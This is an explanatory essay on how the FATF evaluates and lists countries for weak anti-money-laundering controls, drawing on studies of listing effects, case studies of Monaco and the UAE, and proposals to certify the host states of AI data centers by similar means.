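The G7 governments set up the FATF in 1989 to keep drug money out of banks, and its members expanded its work to cover terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001. It has about 40 members, including the United States, China, India and Brazil, as well as the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies that use the same standards, such as MONEYVAL in Europe and the Asia/Pacific Group. According to the FATF (2025), this network includes more than 200 jurisdictions and observers.

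The standards consist of 40 Recommendations. Banks must identify each customer and the person who ultimately owns or controls it, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Lawyers, estate agents, casinos and some other businesses have similar duties. Governments must supervise the banks, be able to freeze and confiscate criminal money, and help foreign investigators.

Governments promise to follow the Recommendations and then write them into their own laws. Parliaments do not ratify the Recommendations, and courts cannot enforce them directly, because they are not a treaty. They have therefore been much easier to adopt and revise than a treaty. The FATF can change a Recommendation as soon as its members agree, whereas the 1986 convention on ship registration has still not taken effect because too few states have joined.

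The members normally meet three times a year and decide by consensus instead of voting. Consensus gives decisions broad support, but it also lets a few determined governments delay or soften them. The members suspended Russia in February 2023 but have never agreed to expel it. AMLP Forum's *FATF calls for enhanced due diligence and countermeasures* reports that the suspension was still in place three years later.

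### The first list, from 2000 to 2006

In February 2000 the FATF published 25 criteria for identifying "non-cooperative countries and territories". They covered practices such as allowing anonymous accounts, hiding the owners of companies and refusing to help foreign investigators. That June it listed 15 jurisdictions. Several, including Panama, the Marshall Islands and the Bahamas, ran open ship registries. The FATF added eight more in 2001, for a total of 23 of the 47 jurisdictions it examined.

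Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, had licensed some 400 offshore banks that had no real presence there. Like a careless ship registry, it was selling legal status to businesses it could not supervise. FATF members took countermeasures against Nauru in December 2001. Nauru later abolished the offshore banks, and the FATF removed it from the list in October 2005. Myanmar, the last country on the list, came off in October 2006.

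The exercise persuaded many governments to pass laws quickly, but listed states objected to the FATF's methods. Its members had written the criteria and applied them only to non-members, although some members also let people set up companies without revealing who owned them. Small states had no seat at the meetings that decided their cases. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank were also uneasy, because they normally work with countries by consent. When they agreed in 2002 to help assess countries' controls on money laundering, the FATF agreed not to start another listing round during the trial period.

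The FATF then created a review group that handled members and non-members in the same way. G20 leaders asked for a tougher process after the financial crisis, and in February 2010 the FATF published the first of its present lists. Greece and Türkiye, both members, were among the countries under monitoring.

### How a country is evaluated

Every country in the network undergoes a mutual evaluation, a review by officials from other countries. They first study its laws, then spend two or three weeks there interviewing supervisors, police, prosecutors and banks. The visit to Canada, for example, took place in November 2025 (FATF, 2026). Members adopted the report in June 2026 and planned to publish it in September or October, after a check for quality and consistency across the network (FATF, 2026). Publication therefore comes most of a year after the visit, and a country normally waits about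 six years for its next evaluation.

The evaluators rate a country's laws separately from how well they work.

| | Laws | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| What they rate | Each of the 40 Recommendations | 11 outcomes, such as whether criminals lose their profits |
| Scale | Compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant | High, substantial, moderate, low |
| Main evidence | Laws, regulations and official powers | Cases, statistics and interviews |

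In 2013 the FATF began rating the effectiveness of a country's measures separately from its laws, after years in which countries could do well largely by passing the right laws. A country that requires every company to tell a public register who owns it could earn the top rating for that law, but still get a low rating for effectiveness if the register has two employees, never checks an entry and has never fined anyone. A similar system for data centers would rate a host country separately on whether it requires operators to identify their tenants and whether it checks that they do.

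### From a bad report to the grey list

The ratings determine whether a country goes to the review group. In the round of evaluations that produced most of the current list, a country qualified if, for example, it received one of the two lowest ratings on at least 20 of the 40 Recommendations, or a low effectiveness rating on at least six of the 11 outcomes. A country could also qualify by refusing to take part in its regional body or to let its report be published on time.

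In October 2024 the FATF changed which of these countries it reviews first. It now gives priority to its own members, to high-income countries unless they have almost no banks, and to countries with financial sectors larger than $10 billion. It leaves out the least developed countries unless its members agree that they pose a significant risk. The change makes sense because a poor country with weak courts may have bad ratings and still handle little of the world's criminal money.

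A country under review normally gets a year to correct its failings before the FATF decides whether to list it, though the least developed countries can have two. In practice, the gap between evaluation and listing is somewhat longer than a year. Four countries joined the grey list in February and June 2026. Going by the dates in FATF (2026), Papua New Guinea joined 17 months after its evaluation report, Bosnia and Herzegovina 18, Iraq 19 and Kuwait 20.

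If a country has not improved enough in the year it is given to fix its deficiencies, the FATF negotiates an action plan with it and asks for a political commitment, usually from a minister. The country then goes on the grey list. Progress during that year can shorten the plan. For example, Kuwait had made significant progress on most of its evaluators' recommendations and received three tasks, while Bosnia and Herzegovina received nine.

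After that, the country reports its progress at the regular meetings, though it can skip a report if it has no immediate deadline. Once the FATF considers the plan substantially complete, it sends a team to check that the reforms have started to work and that the government still supports them. Members then decide whether to remove the country from the list. The visit helps the FATF catch promises that were not carried out, but requiring it can also keep a country on the list when reviewers cannot get in. Syria and Yemen had largely completed their original plans by 2014, but war kept the reviewers out for years, and both countries are still listed.

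### Grey and black lists

The FATF does not ask anyone to punish grey-listed countries, although the names of the lists suggest two degrees of punishment. It doesn't call for extra checks on customers from these countries, and it warns banks against cutting off whole groups of them. It asks other countries only to consider its findings when they assess risk. Banks and governments often react more strongly than the FATF asks.

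The FATF asks other countries to act against those on its black list. It can call for enhanced due diligence, which means banks ask more questions about where a customer's money comes from and watch the customer's transactions more closely. It can also call for countermeasures, such as refusing to let the listed country's banks open branches or limiting financial dealings with that country.

| | Grey list | Black list |
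|---|---|---|
| Official name | Jurisdictions under increased monitoring | High-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action |
| What the FATF asks of others | To consider its findings when assessing risk | To apply extra checks, and in the worst cases countermeasures |
| Countries at the end of October 2026 | 18 | North Korea, Iran and Myanmar |

*FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (Newsroom America, 2026) says that the FATF wants countermeasures against Iran and North Korea but only extra checks for Myanmar. The article is based on a notice that the US Treasury sent to American financial institutions on the day of the decision.

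A government on the grey list has promised reforms, so it can present the listing as cooperation. If it refuses to cooperate or misses its deadlines, it risks the black list. Myanmar joined the grey list in February 2020, missed its last deadline in September 2021 and moved to the black list in October 2022. The US chip rule doesn't give host states a similar sequence of tasks and warnings.

### Monaco, from listing to removal

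In an evaluation adopted in December 2022, MONEYVAL found weaknesses in how Monaco investigated money laundering and confiscated assets. Monaco had time to improve, but in June 2024 the FATF added it and Venezuela to the grey list at a meeting in Singapore (Ednews' *FATF adds Monaco and Venezuela*).

The action plan had six parts. Monaco had to:

- improve its understanding of money laundering linked to income tax fraud committed abroad;
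- send more requests to other countries to find and seize criminal assets there;
- punish more breaches of the rules on money laundering and company ownership;
- finish staffing the office that analyses suspicious transactions, and get better and faster reports from businesses;
- give investigating judges and prosecutors more resources, and impose penalties severe enough to deter;
- seize more property suspected of coming from crime.

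The part about foreign tax fraud most resembles the problem of offshore computing. Monaco does not tax the income of most of its residents, so it loses no revenue when someone hides income from another country's tax office. Its banks and estate agents may even gain a customer. The FATF told Monaco to look for a crime that costs other governments money. A state that hosts offshore computing would similarly have to look for tenants whose models cause harm abroad.

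Several of the tasks required increases that reviewers could count. Such targets make it harder for a government to claim progress just by passing a law, but prosecutors could also meet them by sending weak requests or pursuing small cases. Monaco therefore still had to convince a visiting team.

In June 2026 the FATF decided that Monaco had substantially completed its plan. In September, before the FATF's on-site visit, *Monaco reports major progress in anti-money laundering fight, FATF plans on-site visit* (Brodie, 2026) described the government's preparations. On 30 October the FATF removed Monaco from the list, 28 months after adding it and nearly four years after the evaluation.

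Some supervision continues after a country leaves the grey list. According to Brodie's *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality* (2026), Monaco must keep working with MONEYVAL to maintain its reforms. It also remains on the European Union's separate list of high-risk countries until the European Commission decides otherwise.

Monaco is a wealthy state of about 39,000 people, and its banks and property market depend heavily on its reputation. A government with less money or less to lose might well have taken longer. The dates are evidence that the process can lead to detailed reforms, but not of how much less criminal money now passes through Monaco.

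### The rest of the October 2026 meeting

The FATF removed three other countries at the same meeting and added none. 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026) gives the dates the three joined the list.

| Country | Joined the grey list | Time on it |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | October 2022 | 4 years |
| Bulgaria | October 2023 | 3 years |
| Monaco | June 2024 | 2 years and 4 months |
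| Côte d'Ivoire | October 2024 | 2 years |

All four countries had passed the same stage in June, when the FATF found their plans substantially complete. Bulgaria's plan included checking the accuracy of its register of company owners and investigating high-level corruption. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had to assign supervisors to businesses outside banking and give its financial intelligence office enough resources. Each plan required a government to build up public agencies and put them to work, which helps explain why even the fastest took two years.

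According to 品傳媒, the deadlines for all ten items in Vietnam's plan had passed in May 2025. The FATF expressed serious concern and said it would consider its next step if it saw no concrete progress by February 2027. If it called for extra checks, Vietnam would join Myanmar on the black list. The FATF will consider countermeasures against Myanmar if Myanmar makes no progress by February.

The FATF does not automatically impose a heavier penalty when a country misses a deadline. Cameroon and Haiti had also missed all their deadlines by June 2026, but the FATF only encouraged them to continue, and acknowledged Haiti's difficult security and economic situation. This flexibility spares governments that are trying under terrible conditions, but it also makes the consequences harder to predict and allows political influence.

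### Extending the standards to crypto

Cryptocurrency businesses gave the FATF a problem similar to the one offshore computing poses. A company can serve customers anywhere over a network, and it can change its legal home far more easily than a bank with branches can. The FATF identified the risk in 2014, added crypto assets to its standards in 2018 and issued detailed rules in 2019, according to Asianet Newsable's *FATF plenary in Mexico City declares war on global fraud epidemic*.

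The FATF extended an existing Recommendation to businesses that exchange, transfer or look after crypto assets for other people, giving them duties much like those of banks. At a minimum, a company must have a licence or registration in the country where it was created. Other countries may also require one if the company operates from their territory or serves customers there. A company that incorporates in a lenient country can therefore still face supervision where it does business.

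The Travel Rule, as the industry calls it, requires a crypto business to send the names of the sender and recipient with a transfer to another crypto business. The FATF lets countries set lighter requirements for transfers below a threshold of up to $1,000. The rule works only if both businesses can handle the information. An exchange in Singapore may follow it while its counterpart in another country has no such duty and no system for receiving the names.

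By July 2026, 83% of surveyed jurisdictions had passed Travel Rule laws, according to ANI's *FATF* (2026), though many were still struggling to implement them. Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF publishes targeted update on implementation of the FATF standards* (2026) reports that more jurisdictions had also assessed the risks from crypto. The FATF therefore took about five years to go from noticing the risk to writing detailed rules, and most countries took up to seven more to legislate, even though a worldwide network of reviewers was already in place.

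Countries are further behind on decentralised finance, in which software carries out trades and loans without a conventional company in the middle. ANI's *FATF Flags Rising DeFi Misuse by Criminals* (2026) reports that almost 93% of jurisdictions had not applied the standards to it. The FATF found that many of these services have some central control despite their name. If someone can change the software or collects the fees, a supervisor may have a person or company to regulate.

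At its October meeting the FATF also launched a special review of jurisdictions with significant crypto activity. It will publish the first results in June 2027 and more in October. According to 品傳媒, the FATF plans to choose the jurisdictions by objective standards, but has published neither the standards nor the names. It will follow up faster than in an ordinary evaluation and offer training to governments that need it.

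Choosing countries by the size of their crypto industry should focus attention where failure would matter most. It also avoids waiting for the next full evaluation, by which time a large exchange could have relocated more than once. But a country cannot prepare properly until it knows whether it is under review and how reviewers will judge it.

### Members, non-members and large financial centers

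The complaint from 2000 that members judge non-members still has some force. None of the 22 jurisdictions on the grey list in June 2026, four of which have since left it, was an FATF member, although Kuwait is represented through the Gulf Cooperation Council. The governments deciding on these listings were therefore not on the list themselves. This does not prove bias, because FATF members are mostly larger economies with more experienced police and supervisors.

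Members can also use their seats to pursue other disputes. At the October meeting India raised Pakistan's failure to act against Masood Azhar, a militant leader whom the United Nations has designated a terrorist. The FATF's president said that Pakistan was taking measures against terrorist financing, according to Hindustan Times' *FATF chief* (2026). India's complaint may have been justified, but Pakistan, which is not a member, did not have an equal say in the body that would decide on it.

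Critics also object that the largest financial centers escape listing. No G7 country has ever been on the grey list. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about company owners, but the country's other ratings were too good for it to qualify for review. Counting ratings can hide how much a single weakness matters, since anonymous companies in the world's largest financial center could help more criminals than 20 failures in a small economy. Congress approved a register of company owners in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting to it. A year later, the FATF visited the United States for its next evaluation (FATF, 2026).

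The FATF replies that it holds every country to the same standards, evaluates them all by the same method, and does not exempt its members. It listed Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, although both were members. It also evaluates wealthy centers, and in February 2026 it adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore (FATF, 2026). The British Virgin Islands, where many foreign-owned companies are registered, is on the grey list. The changes of October 2024 should shift some of the FATF's attention from the poorest countries to ones like these.

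The FATF has also invited some non-members to its meetings. Nigeria and Jamaica joined Kenya as guests in October 2025, under a programme that the FATF (2025) says will broaden regional perspectives. Their presence gives other governments a better chance to explain their circumstances. But guests do not become members, and Kenya has been on the grey list since February 2024.

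## What grey-listing does to a country

The grey list carries no formal penalty, yet governments have spent years on reforms to get off it. The usual explanation is that foreign banks make it slower and more expensive to do business with a listed country.

### How a list becomes pressure on a government

The political scientist Julia Morse calls this process unofficial market enforcement. Suppose a grower in Kenya, which is grey-listed, sells roses to a wholesaler in Amsterdam. The grower's bank in Nairobi has no branch in Europe, so it keeps an account with a large bank in Frankfurt, its correspondent bank, which handles its euro payments. After the listing, the Frankfurt bank gives Kenya a higher risk rating, asks for more invoices and asks who owns the farm. A payment that used to take two days now takes a week, and the Nairobi bank passes its extra costs on to the grower. The Frankfurt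 bank may close the account if Kenyan business earns it too little to pay for the checks.

The grower and the Nairobi bank now have a reason to press ministers for the reforms that the FATF wants, even though banks seldom ask for stricter rules for themselves. Morse says that in many listed countries the bankers' association raised the alarm, sometimes with politicians who had never heard of the FATF.

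Each step in this chain can fail.

| Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Foreign banks raise the country's risk rating | They trust the list and fear fines for handling criminal money |
| Payments and credit become more expensive | The country needs foreign banks and has no easy substitute |
| Local banks and firms lobby for reform | They know why their costs rose, and the government listens to them |
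| The government reforms | It has the staff to do so, and gains more from leaving the list than from lax rules |

Fines give banks a strong reason to be cautious. Morse puts 2021 fines for failures in money-laundering controls at close to $2 billion. The British bank Standard Chartered once paid $1.1 billion for money-laundering and sanctions breaches. By comparison, a bank earns very little from holding an account for a small Kenyan bank. In *Clean Money, High Costs?*, Stebunovs (2025) found that money-laundering risk raises the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. The grey list therefore gets much of its force from bank regulators in places like New York and London.

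How much banks rely on the list is less certain. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) explain in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* that many banks have automated systems that change a country's rating only when the FATF publishes its decision. But a large bank may screen its customers against hundreds of lists and also buy detailed data on individual companies. If it already knows who owns the flower farm, it may learn little from Kenya's listing. The standard questionnaire that big international banks use to vet each other has over 100 questions, none of which is about the FATF's lists.

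### What happens to payments and investment

The most direct evidence comes from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) compared monthly numbers of cross-border payments with the dates of FATF listings between 2004 and 2014. After a country was grey-listed, the number of payments it received from abroad fell by up to 10%, while the number it sent did not change. This fits the Kenyan example, in which a foreign bank hesitates over new business from a listed country. But they found only limited evidence of an effect on trade, so some companies may have put up with the delays or found another way to pay.

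In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied how grey-listing affects capital inflows, the money that foreigners lend to a country or invest in it. A country with weak courts or a failing economy might lose investment even without being listed, so simply comparing inflows before and after listing could mislead. To account for this, Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 candidate variables, from exchange rates to US interest rates, and used a statistical method called lasso to select those that helped to predict either investment or listing. They then estimated the effect of listing with those variables held constant.

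Inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP on average, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The data are quarterly, so a country with a quarterly GDP of $10 billion would lose about $760 million of inflows in that quarter. During the 2008 financial crisis, only a quarter of emerging and developing countries had a larger quarterly drop. The estimate is 4.8% if the researchers include one quarter on either side of the listing and 8.2% if they include four. Quarters around a listing made up just 0.7% of the data, so a few unusual countries could strongly affect the result.

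Lagarda and Verastegui of the Inter-American Development Bank had data on more listed countries and found a smaller effect. Using a method similar to the IMF paper's, they estimated that banking and capital inflows fell by between 1.3% and 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also compared each country's inflows in the quarters just before and just after the FATF published its decision, and found that banking inflows dropped by 1.25% of quarterly GDP and capital inflows by 1.43%. To check for coincidence, they repeated this calculation 500 times with false listing dates taken from other FATF meetings, and the estimates clustered around zero.

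When a country left the list, it regained only 40% to 70% of what it had lost. A bank that has closed an account and moved its staff to other work has little reason to return quickly. Capital inflows fell by about 2.5% of quarterly GDP in emerging economies, compared with 1.2% in rich ones.

### Why some studies find no effect

Kudrle's 2009 study of 38 tax havens found little sign that listing changed their share of offshore banking. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro examined 126 countries in *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows* (2017) and concluded that listing generally has no stigma effect. Morse, by contrast, found a large fall in foreign bank lending.

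| Study | Countries | Period | Data | Effect of listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | 38 tax havens | 2000–2007 | Shares of offshore banking | Little or none |
| Balakina and colleagues | 126 | 1996–2014 | Annual capital flows | None in general |
| Collin and colleagues | All those on SWIFT | 2004–2014 | Monthly payments | Up to 10% fewer payments received |
| Morse | 39, of which 10 listed | 2010–2015 | Quarterly bank lending | Fall of 15–16% |
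| Kida and Paetzold | 81, of which 28 listed | 2000–2017 | Quarterly capital inflows | Fall of 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86, of which 45 listed | 2000–2024 | Quarterly inflows | Fall of 1.3–2.6% of GDP |

Part of the disagreement comes from timing. Kida and Paetzold saw inflows drop sharply and then recover within a few quarters, and annual figures can hide a dip like that. Banks may also react while the FATF is still evaluating a country, so a study that measures only from the day of listing would miss some of the loss. The two studies that found no effect rely heavily on data from before 2010, when the FATF's listing process was different.

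The effect of a listing also depends on the type of country. Some customers choose a tax haven because it asks few questions, and a listing may attract them. One of the Balakina study's co-authors wrote on Oxford Law Blogs in 2016 that the stigma, meant as a stick, can become "a carrot". A country that depends on secrecy for income could gain some customers and lose others, so the total might hardly change.

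Morse's estimate is fragile because gaps in the data left only ten listed countries in the calculation. A simpler calculation that keeps all 47 countries listed in those years, and 88 that were never listed, gives a fall of 2.3%, which could easily be due to chance. A newer method, applied to listings from 2010 to 2020, also finds no significant effect on bank lending, investment or World Bank aid. But its range for bank lending, from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%, is too wide to confirm or rule out the drop Morse found.

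The 2026 estimates deserve the most weight because they draw on 45 listed countries and tie part of the change to the date of publication. They suggest that a typical emerging economy suffers a moderate loss, part of which lasts after the listing ends. Many officials seem to expect worse, and that fear alone can lead to reforms, though it might fade if governments saw their neighbours get through a listing with little damage.

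### Laws on paper and what people do

Listing has a better record of changing laws than of changing conduct. Morse reports that about 20 countries had strong laws against financing terrorism in 2009, the year before the FATF began publishing its present lists, and more than 100 had them about six years later. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse argues that a list can lead governments to change their laws if the body behind it is a credible judge and the countries compete for investment. Listed countries passed these laws sooner than others, but they also had action plans setting out what the laws should contain, and often help from foreign experts, so fear of how banks would react probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

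In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether businesses obey such laws by posing as customers. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries, asking for a company that nobody could trace to its owner. Under the FATF's standards, the firms should have asked for proof of identity. The researchers used 21 invented identities, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014). Some of these customers seemed harmless, while others showed warning signs, such as a possible link to terrorism or corruption, or offered to pay extra.

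Just over half of the replies asked for proper identification, 26% asked for something less, and 22% asked for no identity documents. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (AJPS, 2014) reports that firms in tax havens followed the rules significantly more often than firms in the rich countries of the OECD. An offer to pay extra made firms less likely to comply. Mentioning the FATF in the email made no significant difference.

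The tax havens' good result is some evidence that outside pressure works. The FATF had listed several of them in 2000, and many had since begun to license and inspect the firms that set up companies. The United States had never been listed, and most of its incorporation firms had no legal duty to ask who their customers were. But tax havens could also have done better because company formation is a large local industry, which gives their regulators a reason to watch it closely.

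Showing that the rules reduce crime is harder still. Lee, Fracassi and Roukny's *No Country for Dirty Money?* used the staggered dates of FATF evaluations to estimate their effects. Detected money-laundering cases rose by 37%, but the study found no measurable effect on fraud, drug trafficking or human trafficking. Stronger rules also reduced trade between countries by 4%, mainly in goods that launderers prefer, and raised foreign direct investment by 8%. Investors may therefore welcome the reforms that follow a listing even if they dislike the listing itself.

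There is at least one sign that behaviour changed beyond the banks. According to RFBerlin's *When Offshore Money Comes Home*, business activity fell sharply and stayed lower in US counties with many links to Caribbean offshore centers after those centers tightened their rules in 2009. It would be hard to explain why businesses in Florida or New York were affected if the new laws had existed only on paper.

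### The United Arab Emirates on the grey list

The UAE, now one of the main hosts of AI data centers, was an unusually rich and well-connected target for grey-listing. In an April 2020 evaluation, the FATF found that the country had many of the necessary laws but prosecuted few money launderers, especially in Dubai, given how much gold, property and trade passed through it. The government set up an office to coordinate reforms and a special court for money-laundering cases. The FATF judged this insufficient and put the UAE on the grey list on 4 March 2022.

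The seven-part action plan required the UAE, among other things, to ask other countries for help in investigations more often, get more and better reports of suspicious transactions, prosecute more launderers and stop people from evading United Nations sanctions. From mid-2022, estate agents and lawyers had to report property sales involving at least 55,000 dirhams (about $15,000) in cash, or any payment in cryptocurrency. Officials said fines for breaking the rules more than tripled between 2022 and 2023. The FATF removed the UAE from the list on 23 February 2024, just under two years after adding it.

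Critics doubted that the UAE's behaviour had changed as much as its statistics. In June 2022 police in Dubai arrested Atul and Rajesh Gupta, two brothers whom South Africa wanted to try for fraud and money laundering, which they deny. In February 2023 a Dubai court refused to extradite them. The anti-corruption group Transparency International questioned the decision to remove the UAE from the grey list. The European Commission proposed taking the country off the European Union's own high-risk list, but the European Parliament blocked this in April 2024. The EU did not remove it until the summer of 2025.

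In May 2024 a group of news organisations published Dubai Unlocked, an investigation of leaked property records, which found that alleged criminals and people under sanctions owned homes in the city. The same month, the Swiss charity Swissaid estimated that in 2022 the UAE had imported 405 tonnes of gold from Africa that had not been declared for export. Both findings are serious, but the data come mostly from 2022 or earlier, when many of the reforms were new or still to come. They show how large the problem was then, but not whether it had shrunk by the time the FATF made its decision.

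Foreign direct investment in the UAE did not fall. The UN body UNCTAD puts it at about $21 billion in 2021, $23 billion in 2022 and $31 billion in 2023. Kida and Paetzold estimate that a listing reduces direct investment by an average of 3% of GDP while its effect lasts. In an economy of roughly $500 billion, that would have been about $15 billion over a full year, enough to be obvious in UNCTAD's figures.

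Inflows to the UAE might have grown even faster without the listing. Russia had invaded Ukraine eight days before the listing, and rich Russians were moving money to Dubai. High oil prices also made the whole region attractive to investors. Even so, the UAE reformed without any visible loss of investment. Its leaders wanted Dubai and Abu Dhabi to rank with London and Singapore as financial centers, and being listed alongside Syria and Yemen worked against that goal, so reputation may have been a stronger motive than money.

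### Harm to charities and families

Banks cannot easily tell which customers in a listed country are criminals, and the cheapest precaution is to drop a whole group of them, which bankers call de-risking. Neapolis University Pafos' *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring by the FATF* (2025) names charities and small money-transfer firms among the customers that banks may refuse to avoid trouble with regulators. A charity that pays nurses in a war zone sends small sums there, often through several banks, and in compliance software these payments can look much like financing for an armed group.

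Families who live on remittances, the money that relatives send from abroad, have few alternatives. According to Morse, sending money to the Philippines became much more expensive while the country was on the list. Banks also cut off countries that the FATF has never listed. In 2013 the British bank Barclays decided to close the accounts of most of its money-transfer customers, including Dahabshiil, the largest firm sending money to Somalia. Somalia had almost no banks, and many families there relied on such firms to receive money for food and school fees. Dahabshiil won a court order that delayed the closure, but lost the account the following year.

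Lagarda and Verastegui could not separate lawful from criminal money in their data, but they conclude that a fall as large as the one they measured must include a good deal of lawful business. Some payments probably moved to cash couriers or cryptocurrency, where the authorities can see less of them. If so, a listing may make some criminal money harder to detect while also driving some honest customers out of banks.

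The FATF has acknowledged these problems. In 2021 it started a project on the unintended effects of its standards. In 2023 it revised its recommendation on charities, telling governments to focus on the few charities that terrorists might realistically abuse. In February 2025 it changed its standards again to encourage simpler checks on low-risk customers. Its 2024 decision to spare most of the least developed countries from review should also protect some of the poorest people from harm.

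These changes do little to alter banks' incentives. A regulator may fine a bank heavily for handling a terrorist's money but will rarely punish it for refusing a charity's account. As long as that is so, many compliance officers will keep refusing such accounts, whatever the FATF advises.

### When listing has moved a government

Foreign bank lending to the Philippines hardly changed when the FATF first listed the country, Morse says, but dropped steeply after the FATF threatened to move it to a more serious category. Millions of Filipino families receive money from abroad. Remittance companies had a powerful argument when they asked for new laws, because a large group of people were losing money and the government needed their votes.

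Türkiye was slower, spending years under monitoring without passing an adequate law against financing terrorism. In October 2012 the FATF said it would suspend Türkiye's membership on 22 February 2013 unless the law was in place. Parliament passed it on 7 February. The demand was precise, the deadline was close, and parliament could meet it with one vote. Bulgaria, which had to build up agencies instead, needed three years to leave the list.

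A government must also be able to do what the FATF asks. Monaco and the UAE could hire investigators and buy computer systems within months. Haiti cannot do the same. Armed gangs control much of its capital, and more pressure from foreign banks will not give it working courts.

The threat of listing is weakest against governments that have little left to lose. North Korea and Iran have been on the black list for most of its existence. American and other sanctions had already cut them off from most foreign banks, so listing could do little more harm. Neither country has exporters or bankers who are free to campaign for a change of policy.

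## Proposals to certify or list the host states of AI data centers

The FATF's lists work mainly because banks fear fines and treat a listed country as riskier. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed international bodies that would similarly assess how well a country supervises AI companies on its territory. No government has set one up yet.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed plan. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify the countries that meet them, rather than individual companies or models. The scheme would not cover military or intelligence systems.

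To earn a certificate, a country would need suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. As one possible standard, the authors sketch three kinds of licence that the country would have to require:

- for models that take more than a set amount of computing to train, such as 10²⁴ operations;
- for companies that train models above a compute limit;
- for data centers above a certain size, such as 1,000 specialised chips, and their operators.

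The data center licence matters most for a host state. A licensed operator would have to account for every chip it bought, protect its customers' models from theft, report customers that trained the most advanced models, and refuse to rent to unlicensed companies. The British operator would need a Portuguese licence for its data center near Lisbon, and it could serve the South Korean developer only if the developer had a licence too. Either South Korea, where the developer has its directors, or Portugal, where the chips are, could issue the developer's licence, so the two regulators would have to agree on who does.

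Participating countries would enforce the certificate through trade. They would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export chips to it. If Portugal lost its certificate, a developer that trained its model near Lisbon might be unable to sell it in much of the world, and the data center's operator might be unable to buy more chips. Both would have reason to leave Portugal or to press its government to improve its supervision.

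Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade bans a condition of certification. Governments usually prefer to let others bear the burden of punishing a rule-breaker, but under this condition a country that kept trading with an uncertified host would put its own certificate at risk. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that governments would find this stricter version harder to agree on. If a large market left, others might drop the bans too.

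### What the plan takes from aviation, shipping and banking

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it leaves penalties to governments. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States, so airlines can lose some of their most valuable routes because their government neglected its inspectors.

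The plan borrows the IMO's audits of states from shipping, although most of the pressure in that industry comes from port inspections. It also borrows the FATF's practice in banking of rating both whether a country's laws exist and whether they work.

Aviation is a good model for judging a country by its oversight, but an airline that flies abroad has to land at a foreign airport, where it can be refused. An AI developer can sell access to its model over a network, and a model used only in the developer's home country may never reach a market that could refuse it.

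As evidence that such schemes work, Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. They also report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's Recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Better aircraft must explain much of the fall in accidents. The compliance figures mostly reflect countries' laws, and Trager and colleagues note that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

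### Other designs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would help countries adopt compatible rules and might later check whether they followed them. The least intrusive check would be self-reporting by governments, followed by reviews of national regulation, like the FATF's, and then inspections of large data centers. Ho and colleagues expect more intrusive checks to be harder to agree on.

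In their plan for know-your-customer checks, Egan and Heim propose an intergovernmental body on compute controls, modelled on the FATF. Its members would share information about risks and align their checks, which would make it harder for a customer refused in one country to rent computing power in another. The United States would begin with diplomacy and threaten to withhold chips only as a last resort. This plan is narrower than Trager and colleagues' and probably easier to start, because governments could agree on how to identify a customer before they agreed on what makes a model safe.

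Later proposals have mostly moved away from certifying countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) combines national regulation with AI counterparts to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit large models and could pause their development. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) favours internationally recognised certificates for AI systems, issued by accredited private auditors. Such a certificate could help a developer sell its model abroad, but it would not show whether the host state could remove a dangerous tenant from a data center.

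*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) stays closer to the earlier plans. It calls for an international consensus on managing compute and chips, and names ICAO, the IMO and the World Trade Organization (WTO) as models. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a UN University working paper, warns that no existing institution can be "copy-pasted" for advanced AI and recommends that a UN body build consensus and leave technical regulation to others.

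Any scheme that judges host states needs a standard, an assessor that governments trust, a sanction, and a way for a country to regain good standing.

### The missing standard

Port inspectors and bank examiners have specific rules to apply, such as the number of lifeboats a ship must carry or the requirement that a bank identify a customer's owner. The nearest equivalents for AI are two laws and a set of promises.

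The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026). Developers must document their models. If a model poses systemic risk, they must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the law's main subjects as safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers.

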